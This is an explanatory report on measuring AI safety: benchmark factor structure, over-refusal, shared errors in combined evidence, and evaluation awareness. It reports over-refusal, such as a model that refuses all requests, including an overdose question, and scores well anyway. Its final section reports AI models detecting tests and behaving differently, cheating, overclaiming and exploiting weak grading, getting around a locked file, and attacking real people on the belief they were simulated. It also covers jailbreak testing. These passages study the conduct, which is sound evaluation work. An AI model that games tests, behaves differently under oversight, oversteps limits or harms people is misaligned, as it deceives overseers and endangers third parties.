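HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A single factor with a negative loading for OR-Bench-Hard could explain that pattern, but not truthfulness, which correlated at only 0.01 with refusal strictness. Contextual harm was less distinct from refusal strictness than truthfulness was, with a correlation of 0.65.

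If an evaluator averages HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, these signs mean that the third score partly cancels the other two. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes the average much more coherent, and a 25-item test then reproduces the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79. But the reversed average rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness well but is a poor measure of safety.

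The number of factors is less certain than the finding that one is not enough. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the individual items directly, two factors scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, but predictions for models left out of the fit improved noticeably up to three factors. They regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

Their sample is also limited because related models are not independent cases, and 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba's Qwen family and another 19 from Mistral. The Anthropic models were all from the 4.5 generation or earlier, so the factors may differ among today's leading models. Factor analysis describes how the models in a particular group differ, so a different group can produce different factors. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that three studies of capability found three, one and two factors respectively, and attributes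 the disagreement mainly to their different models and benchmarks.

The judges are a more serious problem. In the table, the three factors correspond to three ways of grading. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer test whether models refuse harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but neither shares a factor with HarmBench. Each shares a factor with a benchmark that has a different purpose but a similar kind of judge. If a judge makes more mistakes on some AI models than on others, as Chouldechova and colleagues found, those mistakes will make scores rise and fall together on all the benchmarks with that judge, and this shared variation will appear as a latent variable in a factor analysis. Grading the same answers with several kinds of judge would help separate the models' behaviour from the judges' errors.

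A larger comparison makes this explanation more plausible. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks with the same scoring format were sometimes more strongly correlated than benchmarks for the same concept. Safety benchmarks meant to measure one concept, such as bias, were often only weakly correlated. Model rankings on one popular bias test were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. "Bias", like "safety", may therefore cover several quantities.

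### Capability comes closer to one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single scale of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method. The current version, as Epoch AI explains it, uses the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

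C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A Bayesian calculation estimates all three from the scores alone, with a separate noise level for each benchmark. The researchers then set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The index can compare two models that took different sets of tests, as long as other models took enough tests from both sets to link them. It is in effect an evidence synthesis with capability as the shared latent variable.

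The data support this choice fairly well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of capability benchmarks, and pairs from different categories correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79). Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 model.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component explained about half the variance in capability scores, close to the 47% for safety, although the two analyses used different methods. The clearer difference is that every benchmark had a positive weight on the main capability component, whereas some safety scores moved in opposite directions and others were unrelated. Most of the remaining variation in capability scores looked like noise, but a second component, of borderline statistical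 significance, separated Claude models, which were better at agent tasks and worse at vision and mathematics, from OpenAI's.

Critics doubt that the capability scale measures one thing. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is often a proxy for model size. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the distances on the scale depend on the statistical model, as they do for IQ, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. Both criticisms seem right, but the scale can still put models in a useful order.

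Krakauer suggests that the single scale may describe newer models less well. On four benchmarks, the main component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These groups contained just eight and four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

In 2024, researchers worried that safety benchmarks mostly measured the same capability scale. Ren and colleagues found that model rankings on many of these benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. They called the resulting confusion "safetywashing" because a developer could present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety.

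Later evidence is more mixed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, scored about 20 models on two tests of knowledge and correlated the results with other behaviour. Models that knew more were better at completing retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge had almost no correlation (0.08) with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With about twice as many models, the correlation was −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks, although chance could explain both changes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Capability affects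 some safety scores, but an analyst can't assume that it raises them.

### A cause or a summary

Finding a strong common factor does not establish what kind of thing the factor is. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of measurement model. In a reflective model, the latent variable causes the scores, as an infection causes the antibodies that blood tests detect. In a formative model, the scores make up the variable, as the prices of food, rent and fuel make up a cost-of-living index.

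Correlations alone often can't show whether there is one latent variable or several. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one ability governs performance on many tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

Whether safety is a latent variable, like the prevalence of a disease, or an index, like the cost of living, affects how a synthesis should handle missing and conflicting evidence. Dropping a clinic's records makes an estimate of a city's prevalence less certain without changing the prevalence itself, but dropping rent from a cost-of-living index changes what the index measures. Two conflicting estimates of prevalence can't both be right, whereas rents can rise while food prices fall, and it would make no sense to explain that gap with a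 bias parameter for food prices. If safety is an index, its components may also conflict without any of the evidence being wrong.

A model that refuses everything scores 100% on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, an average of 67%. A model that refuses 70% of the requests on the first two and answers 55% on the third averages 65%. An index that averages the three scores therefore ranks the useless model higher, and different weights would reverse the order. The data can't determine the right weights, because they depend on how much an evaluator minds each kind of failure.

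If the latent variable is instead treated as a cause, a general readiness to refuse could explain all three scores. The model that refuses everything would fit this explanation perfectly, at the extreme end of the scale. But a greater readiness to refuse isn't always safer, since that model would also refuse to help someone who asks what to do about an overdose.

Some real scoring rules reward a similarly indiscriminate strategy. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model labels records of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The main score gives no direct credit for recognizing a safe record. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program labelling every record "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

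### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that the usual formula suits only the first. More mathematical ability should never make a model worse at a mathematics problem, but a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless. They therefore give each item an ideal band, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

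P(success) = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

The constant A sets the probability to 1 in the middle of the band. For a question about risk with a band from −3 to 1 and a slope of 1.65, a model at −1 always succeeds. A model at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model at 3, which is far too cautious, succeeds about 4% of the time. If there is no upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the two-parameter one.

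This helps explain the results for refusals. A model can't lose points on HarmBench by refusing too much, or on OR-Bench-Hard by refusing too little. The ordinary formula fits each benchmark on its own, but a model must be moderately strict to do well on both, unless it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method by prompting six families of models toward or away from four propensities, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and predictions based on both capabilities and propensities were better than those based on either alone. None of the four was a willingness to help with harm. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides materials for measuring more propensities, which researchers could use to extend these tests.

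Safety scores need to distinguish a model's capability for harm from its tendency to act on it. Suppose a model knows a great deal about dangerous biology but refuses nearly every harmful request. It would get one of the best scores on HarmBench and one of the worst on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge on which Spagliardi and colleagues count correct answers as unsafe. Both scores would be accurate, but an analyst using a single safety variable would have to place the model somewhere in the middle and treat at least one score as an error.

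The two scores fit together if the analyst multiplies a propensity by a capability:

harm rate = share of requests the model complies with × share of those answers that work

Suppose a capable model complies with 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and 80% of its answers work. A weaker model complies with half of such requests, but only 1 in 1,000 of its answers works. Per 1,000 requests, they give 0.8 and 0.5 working answers. If a jailbreak makes both comply every time, the figures become 800 and 1. A single score based on ordinary use would rate the two models about the same and miss this larger difference.

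Some benchmarks mix the two quantities. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and Wang and colleagues note that it counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of the 18 models they compared on this measure, but it is a small model that got only 30.4% on a hard science test with four answer choices. Its AgentHarm score alone doesn't show whether it declined the tasks or tried and failed.

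### Whether red-team results share the same factors

There is little evidence on whether resistance to red-teaming depends on the same factors as benchmark scores. The best comes from Wang and colleagues, who put 50 forbidden requests into three published jailbreak templates. After they adjusted for knowledge, models that were safer on AgentHarm also tended to be more resistant to the jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). The correlation with jailbreak resistance was only 0.21 for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data, and −0.11 for the ability to recognize safe records in R-Judge.

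AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is unsurprising. The jailbreak test also used fixed templates, which makes it a benchmark rather than red-teaming. A standard test retained no common factors in the agent benchmarks, but 18 models were too few to settle the question.

Small samples are especially misleading here. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They found that a quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven models would show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A red team that has attacked only a few models therefore can't establish that its results correlate with a benchmark's.

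A proper test would require one team to attack dozens of models with the same goals, tools and number of tries. Testing all 134 models in the factor analysis, at one day each, would take more than six months of working days. Automated attacks would be faster, but the results might not apply to human attackers. Until someone runs such a test, an analyst has no good reason to treat a red team's success rate as another measurement of refusal strictness.

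### Narrower quantities

An evidence synthesis can estimate the harm rate for one category of harm and one threat without a general safety variable. For example, it could estimate how often ordinary users who ask about self-harm get an answer that encourages it, using both a benchmark and a sample of real conversations. The chance that a skilled attacker can extract instructions for a weapon in one day is a separate quantity, and estimating it would need evidence from attacks.

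Yu and colleagues propose a simple calculation for ordinary use. For each category of request, they multiply the share of benchmark requests that a model does not refuse by the category's share of real requests. Their example combines refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with data from WildChat. Two of their four published results don't match their formula, so the last column here shows recalculated values.

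| Category | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per 100,000 of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the final figures differ by a factor of about 800. These figures are rough because real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the benchmark's, and because a model may respond harmlessly without refusing. Both problems are much easier to model for one category than for safety in general, for example with a bias parameter estimated from graded conversations.

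The factor analysis can still be useful in such a synthesis. If stricter models tend to refuse more in several categories, the analyst can choose a prior in which the harm rates for those categories are correlated. The analyst could then use evidence about one category to help estimate the rate in another, without assuming that the two rates are equal.

People who decide whether to release a model may still want one number. They can estimate the harm rates separately and then combine them into an index, but they have to choose the weights. In this example, if they consider one unrefused self-harm request as bad as 100 unrefused requests for sexual content, sexual content contributes about eight times as much to the total as self-harm does, but self-harm contributes more if they raise that weight to 1,000.

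## What shared errors do to a combined estimate

Sources that measure the same narrow quantity can still have a shared error, where a common cause shifts the results of two or more of them together. A combined estimate that ignores shared errors looks more precise than it is, and comparing the sources with each other won't reveal the problem.

### How much a group of sources is worth

Suppose n sources measure the same quantity equally well. Each source's error has variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. If the analyst averages the n results, the error in the average has variance:

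ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The second term shrinks as n increases, because the unrelated parts of the errors tend to cancel out. The first term comes from the part the errors share. It doesn't depend on n, so adding sources can't reduce it.

If the errors were independent, an average of k sources would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives the number of independent sources that would be equally precise:

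effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This result comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). If ρ is 0.25, three sources are equivalent to 3/1.5, or 2, independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 10/3.25, or about 3.1. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no number of these sources is equivalent to more than 4 independent ones.

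| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 3 sources | 10 sources | Unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the same limit of 1/ρ for experts who each state a probability.

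If an analyst treats ten sources as independent when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.25, the reported interval will be too narrow by a factor of 1.8. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a supposed 95% interval will contain the true value only about 72% of the time.

Adding an imprecise source with an independent error can improve a combined estimate more than adding a precise source whose error is correlated with those already included. For an analyst with one source, adding an equally precise second source whose error has a 0.8 correlation with the first's raises the effective number of independent sources from 1 to 1.1. Adding a source with twice the error variance but an independent error raises it to 1.5.

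Human experts' judgements are often highly correlated, since experts often have similar training and look at the same information. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. They also describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, with a mean correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. If their errors were equally correlated (ρ = 0.60), the 13 forecasters would be worth 1.6 independent ones. But competent forecasters also agree because they are right, so correlations between judgements probably overstate how much error they share.

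Survey statisticians use the same formula for clustered samples. If interviewers question 25 people in one village, they learn less than they would from 25 people scattered across the country, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between members of the same cluster. The effective sample size is the sample size divided by the design effect.

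Kaur applies this to benchmark prompts, which often come from a few templates and their paraphrases. For 25 similar prompts with a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 25 provide about as much information as 7 independent prompts. A benchmark of 520 prompts in groups of 25 would provide about as much as 153. If the model refused all 520, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 1.9%, compared with 0.57% if the prompts were independent.

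Kaur warns that this substitution is rough, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the probability of a clean result. A more careful calculation gives each group of prompts its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with the same correlation. The upper limit is then about 1.2%, still twice the limit for independent prompts.

### Why agreement is no defence

Suppose two sources have the same error, u, and each also has an error of its own:

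y₁ = θ + u + e₁

y₂ = θ + u + e₂

Subtracting one result from the other leaves e₁ − e₂, because the shared error u and the quantity of interest θ both cancel. Averaging the two results gives θ + u + (e₁ + e₂)/2, which contains the shared error in full. Node-splitting and similar conflict tests depend on the difference between two groups of sources, so they can't detect an error that affects both groups equally.

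For example, suppose 2.5% of a city's adults have hepatitis C. Two surveys send their blood samples to the same laboratory, whose test misses one infection in five. Both surveys then report about 2.0%. If each has a standard error of 0.3 points, the combined estimate is 2.0%, with an interval from 1.6% to 2.4%. The surveys agree, but the interval excludes the true figure of 2.5%. Larger surveys would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

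The surveys are about as likely to agree if the laboratory's test is faulty as if it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their agreement is almost no evidence against a shared error. Unusually close agreement may be a reason to look for one. If two errors have a correlation of 0.5, a conflict test that assumes they are independent will produce a p-value below 0.05 only about 0.6% of the time, rather than 5%.

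A source that doesn't share the error can expose it, but the analyst may then blame the wrong source. Suppose a third survey uses a better laboratory and reports 2.5%, and all three surveys are now large enough to have standard errors of 0.1 points. The results clearly conflict, and the third survey fits worst because the other two pull the combined estimate toward their own results. If the analyst dropped the third survey, the remaining two would agree, but the combined estimate would still contain their shared error.

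Unanimity can be misleading for the same reason. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels whose members were each either right or wrong about a question. With independent errors, every member of a panel of a given size would be wrong on about one in 20 million questions. This rose to about one in 2,000 when the hidden variables that determined whether each member was right had a correlation of 0.2, and to about one in 66 when the correlation was 0.5.

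People from different institutions don't necessarily make independent errors. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) cites a study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light. Physicists all over the world checked each other's work, yet for more than a century they overestimated the accuracy of their estimates.

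### Different answers that fit the same data

Medical researchers often have to assess diagnostic tests for an infection without a gold standard, a test accurate enough to serve as the truth. They can give each patient several imperfect tests and treat infection status as a latent variable with two values, infected and uninfected. This approach, called a latent class model, uses the frequency of each combination of results to estimate how common the infection is and how accurate each test is.

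Early versions assumed that test results were independent among people with the same infection status, but this often fails. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two HIV tests that detect closely related antibodies. Three of the tests for tuberculosis in children are also dependent. All three are more likely to be positive in a child who carries more bacteria, so they can all miss the same mild case.

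An example shows why this is hard to correct. Suppose 1,000 people take two tests that never give a false positive. Both tests are positive for 128 people, only the first for 32, only the second for another 32, and neither for the remaining 808.

The second test found 160 infected people, and the first test found 128 of them, or 80%. If the tests are independent, the first test should have found 80% of all infected people. It found 160 in total, so there should be 160/0.8, or 200, infected people. If the tests tend to miss the same people, the true number could be higher.

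| Correlation between results among infected people | Infected people | Share detected by each test | Missed by both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 80% | 8 |
| 0.4 | 240 | 67% | 48 |
| 0.6 | 320 | 50% | 128 |

All three rows reproduce the four counts exactly, so no measure of fit can distinguish between them, even with a larger sample in the same proportions.

Adding tests provides more information but also more possible dependences between them. With three tests, a model that assumes independence has seven unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates per test) and seven independent frequencies to estimate them from. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that the resulting estimates "clearly have no basis" if the assumption fails. With four tests, there are nine unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, which leaves some room to check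 the assumption. But allowing every pair of tests to be dependent, in both infected and uninfected people, adds 12 more unknowns, and the data may then contain too little information for a unique estimate (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, 2021).

An analyst who instead tries a few plausible dependence structures and keeps the one that fits best risks choosing the wrong one. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong structure can bias the estimates of both prevalence and test accuracy, and that when there are few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which structure is wrong.

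### Two arguments for one safety claim

Engineers face a similar problem when they have to show that critical software is safe. The safety case for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain, for instance, used two different arguments. The hope is that each argument will make up for the weaknesses of the other.

Bloomfield and Littlewood explain why more evidence of one kind may not be enough. If a system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, as long as the assumptions behind the tests are true. Suppose the engineer is 99% sure of those assumptions and cautiously treats the claim as false if they are wrong. The doubt about the claim is then about 2%. Further tests without a failure could bring it close to 1% but never below, because the 1% doubt about the assumptions would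 remain.

A second argument can help if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model to find out how much. The claim is again that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and two arguments support it:

- **Testing.** The system completes 4,602 tests without a failure. This relies on a test oracle, which is whatever procedure decides if the system's response to a test was correct.
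- **Verification.** Engineers prove mathematically that the program meets its specification, the formal description of what it should do.

The oracle and the specification could each be wrong. These errors are probably linked, since one misunderstanding of what the system should do could cause both.

In the main numerical example, a system has a 50% chance of being perfect if its specification is correct and a 20% chance if it isn't. Imperfect systems fail once in 1,000 demands on average, though some fail much more or less often. When the specification is correct, verification passes 90% of perfect systems and 10% of imperfect ones. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that every system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

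The specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct. If their errors were independent, there would be a 4% chance that both are wrong. Littlewood and Wright set this chance to 10% to represent the link between the errors. The middle column of results below shows their published doubts, which are the probabilities that the safety claim is false. The other two columns use the same formulas with no link and with a perfect link.

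| Evidence | No link (both wrong 4% of the time) | Linked (10%) | Perfectly linked (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification alone | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Testing alone | 0.066 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Both | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.104 |

When the doubts are linked, adding verification to testing reduces the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062. Multiplying the doubts from the two arguments would give 0.12 × 0.074, or about 0.009, which is about a seventh of 0.062.

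The link explains only part of that gap, because multiplying doubts is usually wrong even for independent evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood call two arguments independent if each gives 90% confidence alone and they give 99% together. The 99% figure is almost exactly right for someone who starts out undecided. But in this example the doubt is only 0.21 before any evidence, and multiplying the two final doubts counts that initial confidence twice. Multiplying the initial odds by the two likelihood ratios counts it only once and gives a doubt of 0.042. The link accounts for most of the remaining gap, from 0.042 to 0.062.

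Littlewood and Wright also give a more encouraging example, in which each argument alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and both together leave 0.045. They describe the doubts about the specification and the oracle as positively linked here too, but their published probabilities imply a negative link. The specification and the oracle are wrong together 10% of the time, compared with 17.5% if they were independent. The second argument reduces the doubt so much partly because it tends to hold when the first one fails. Reversing the link so that it is positive, while keeping the specification and the oracle each as likely to be correct as before, gives doubts of 0.12 for verification, 0.13 for testing and 0.091 for both.

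### When good news lowers confidence

In the last column of the table, verification and testing each reduce the doubt when used alone, but adding verification to testing raises it from 0.088 to 0.104.

This happens because a successful verification is also evidence about the specification. In this example, a system passes half the time if the specification is correct and always passes if the specification is wrong. A pass therefore doubles the odds that the specification is wrong, raising the probability from 20% to 33%. With a perfect link, a wrong specification means the oracle is wrong too, so the 4,602 successful tests provide no evidence. This extra doubt lowers confidence in the claim more than the verification directly raises it.

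Littlewood and Wright found a more dramatic case with a computer search. Confidence in the claim starts at 80%. Verification alone raises it to 96.6% and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raise it to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. In this example, a correct specification leads to a perfect system only about 1% of the time, so a successful verification is roughly a hundred times as probable if the specification is wrong. After the tests, a successful verification raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. A system built to a wrong specification is usually unsafe here, and the tests can't detect this because the oracle is almost certainly wrong as well.

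Littlewood and Wright warn that such reversals may be artefacts of their model. Its pessimistic assumption that a wrong specification lets every system pass makes reversals more likely, and some of the settings look unrealistic. In the dramatic case, the engineer is 99.97% sure of the specification before seeing any evidence. They take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce a reversal. They also found no case in which successful tests lowered confidence after a successful verification, and proved that this can't happen if the claim is that the system is perfect.

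This caution applies less to the main finding, that linked doubts reduce the value of a second argument. The reversals also require that a program be more likely to pass verification when the specification is wrong than when it is correct. Engineers could investigate this by deliberately writing faulty specifications and recording how often programs pass.

### What an analyst needs to model dependence

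Bayesian synthesis doesn't require independent errors. The analyst can add the shared error u to the equations for both hepatitis surveys and give it a prior. If the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard error of the combined estimate rises from 0.21 to 0.45 points. More blood samples can't bring it below 0.4. Littlewood and Wright's model also represents dependence explicitly, by including the probability that the specification and the oracle are both wrong.

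The reply is correct, but the analyst can't get the 0.4 from the surveys. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a similar model and finds that its results are quite sensitive to dependence. The analyst therefore needs information from outside the results being combined.

The most useful kind is a definitive measurement of some cases. In the example with two diagnostic tests, researchers could give a gold-standard test to a random 200 of the 808 people who tested negative twice. They should find about 2 infections if the original tests are independent, 12 if the correlation is 0.4 and 32 if it is 0.6. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarizes follow-up work by Albert and Dodd, who found that having gold-standard results for even a small percentage of cases made estimates of test accuracy insensitive to the assumed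 dependence.

Researchers can also use knowledge of how the tests work to specify which tests are dependent before fitting the model, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends. This may be difficult because researchers are not always sure whether dependence exists, or whether it affects infected people, uninfected people or both (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*).

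Okkaoglu and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps by simulating data based on real studies of HIV, tuberculosis and other diseases. When they specified in the model which pairs of tests were dependent, the estimates were much better than when they assumed independence, though still uneven. They then allowed every pair to be dependent and used priors that pulled small dependences toward zero. This worked reasonably well when only infected people's results were dependent, but the calculations often failed to converge when the pattern of dependence was more complex.

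Another option is to estimate the correlation from past cases in which the truth later became known. A precise estimate takes many cases. If two sources' errors have a correlation of 0.25 across 20 past cases, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. The past errors must also have the same causes as the new ones.

Failing that, the analyst can ask people to judge the correlation. Experiments in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) suggest that experience with the variables and training in an assessment method each help somewhat. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that averaging several people's judgements usually improves accuracy more than having one person use several methods. Those people's errors may also be correlated.

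An analyst who doesn't know ρ can repeat the calculation with several values. For ten equally precise sources, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the effective number of sources from 5.3 to 2.2 and makes the interval about 1.6 times as wide. The plausible values depend on what the sources have in common, such as a laboratory, a set of assumptions or, for tests of an AI model, the program that judges the answers.

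## How AI evaluations come to share errors

A benchmark and a red team can share errors even when different people run them on different days. The model may detect that both are tests, the same program may grade both sets of answers, both may leave out the same harms, or the developer may have used the results of one to prepare the model for the other. Most of these causes make a model look safer than it is, but some can make it look less safe.

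### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can count how often that reasoning mentions a possible test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that overseeing them is getting harder. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

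Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found two other companies' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect such tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models get better at this with each generation, and that this makes it harder to measure how often they break rules outside the laboratory, as Gonzales (2026) reports in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*.

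A model can notice a test without behaving any differently, and in that case the test result is still accurate. Let p be the rate of harmful behaviour when the model doesn't think it is being tested, A the share of test runs that it treats as tests, and M the factor by which this changes its rate of harmful behaviour. If the runs are otherwise alike:

measured rate = p × (1 − A + A × M)

The table shows what a test would report on average if p were 1%. The values of A and M are invented.

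| Runs treated as tests (A) | Effect on harmful behaviour (M) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None (1) | 1.0% |
| 40% | Stops it (0) | 0.6% |
| 95% | Cuts it by 90% (0.1) | 0.15% |
| 95% | Doubles it (2) | 1.95% |

AISI's 96% is evidence about A, but it probably overstates it, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and reject it. An analyst also needs M to correct a benchmark score.

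Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company had an investigator with access to the model's internal activity review transcripts of its automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema rightly complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

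### What happens when a model thinks it is being tested

Researchers can estimate M by changing what a model believes while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that contained a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that told the model the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If the line changed only what the models believed, M on this task was at most about 0.2 for Fable 5.2 and close to 1 for Fable 5.1.

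This was one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. A related comparison suggests how misleading such a test could be. Across all the opportunities to cheat that peralice planted, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 exploited accidental flaws in a task from a public benchmark, and peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

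OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. It studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. But telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate in the opposite direction. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent might mistake a locked file for a test of persistence and try to get around the lock.

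The two results may be compatible. The line peralice added described the benchmark as a measure of agent behaviour, which partly revealed its purpose, and the models came from different companies. Either way, an analyst can't assume that awareness always lowers the measured rate.

A model's belief that its situation is simulated might also raise the rate of harmful behaviour in tests. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) found that the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also attacked frequently in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count such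 behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, rather than dismiss it as something the model would do only in a game. They found similar results with some models from other companies.

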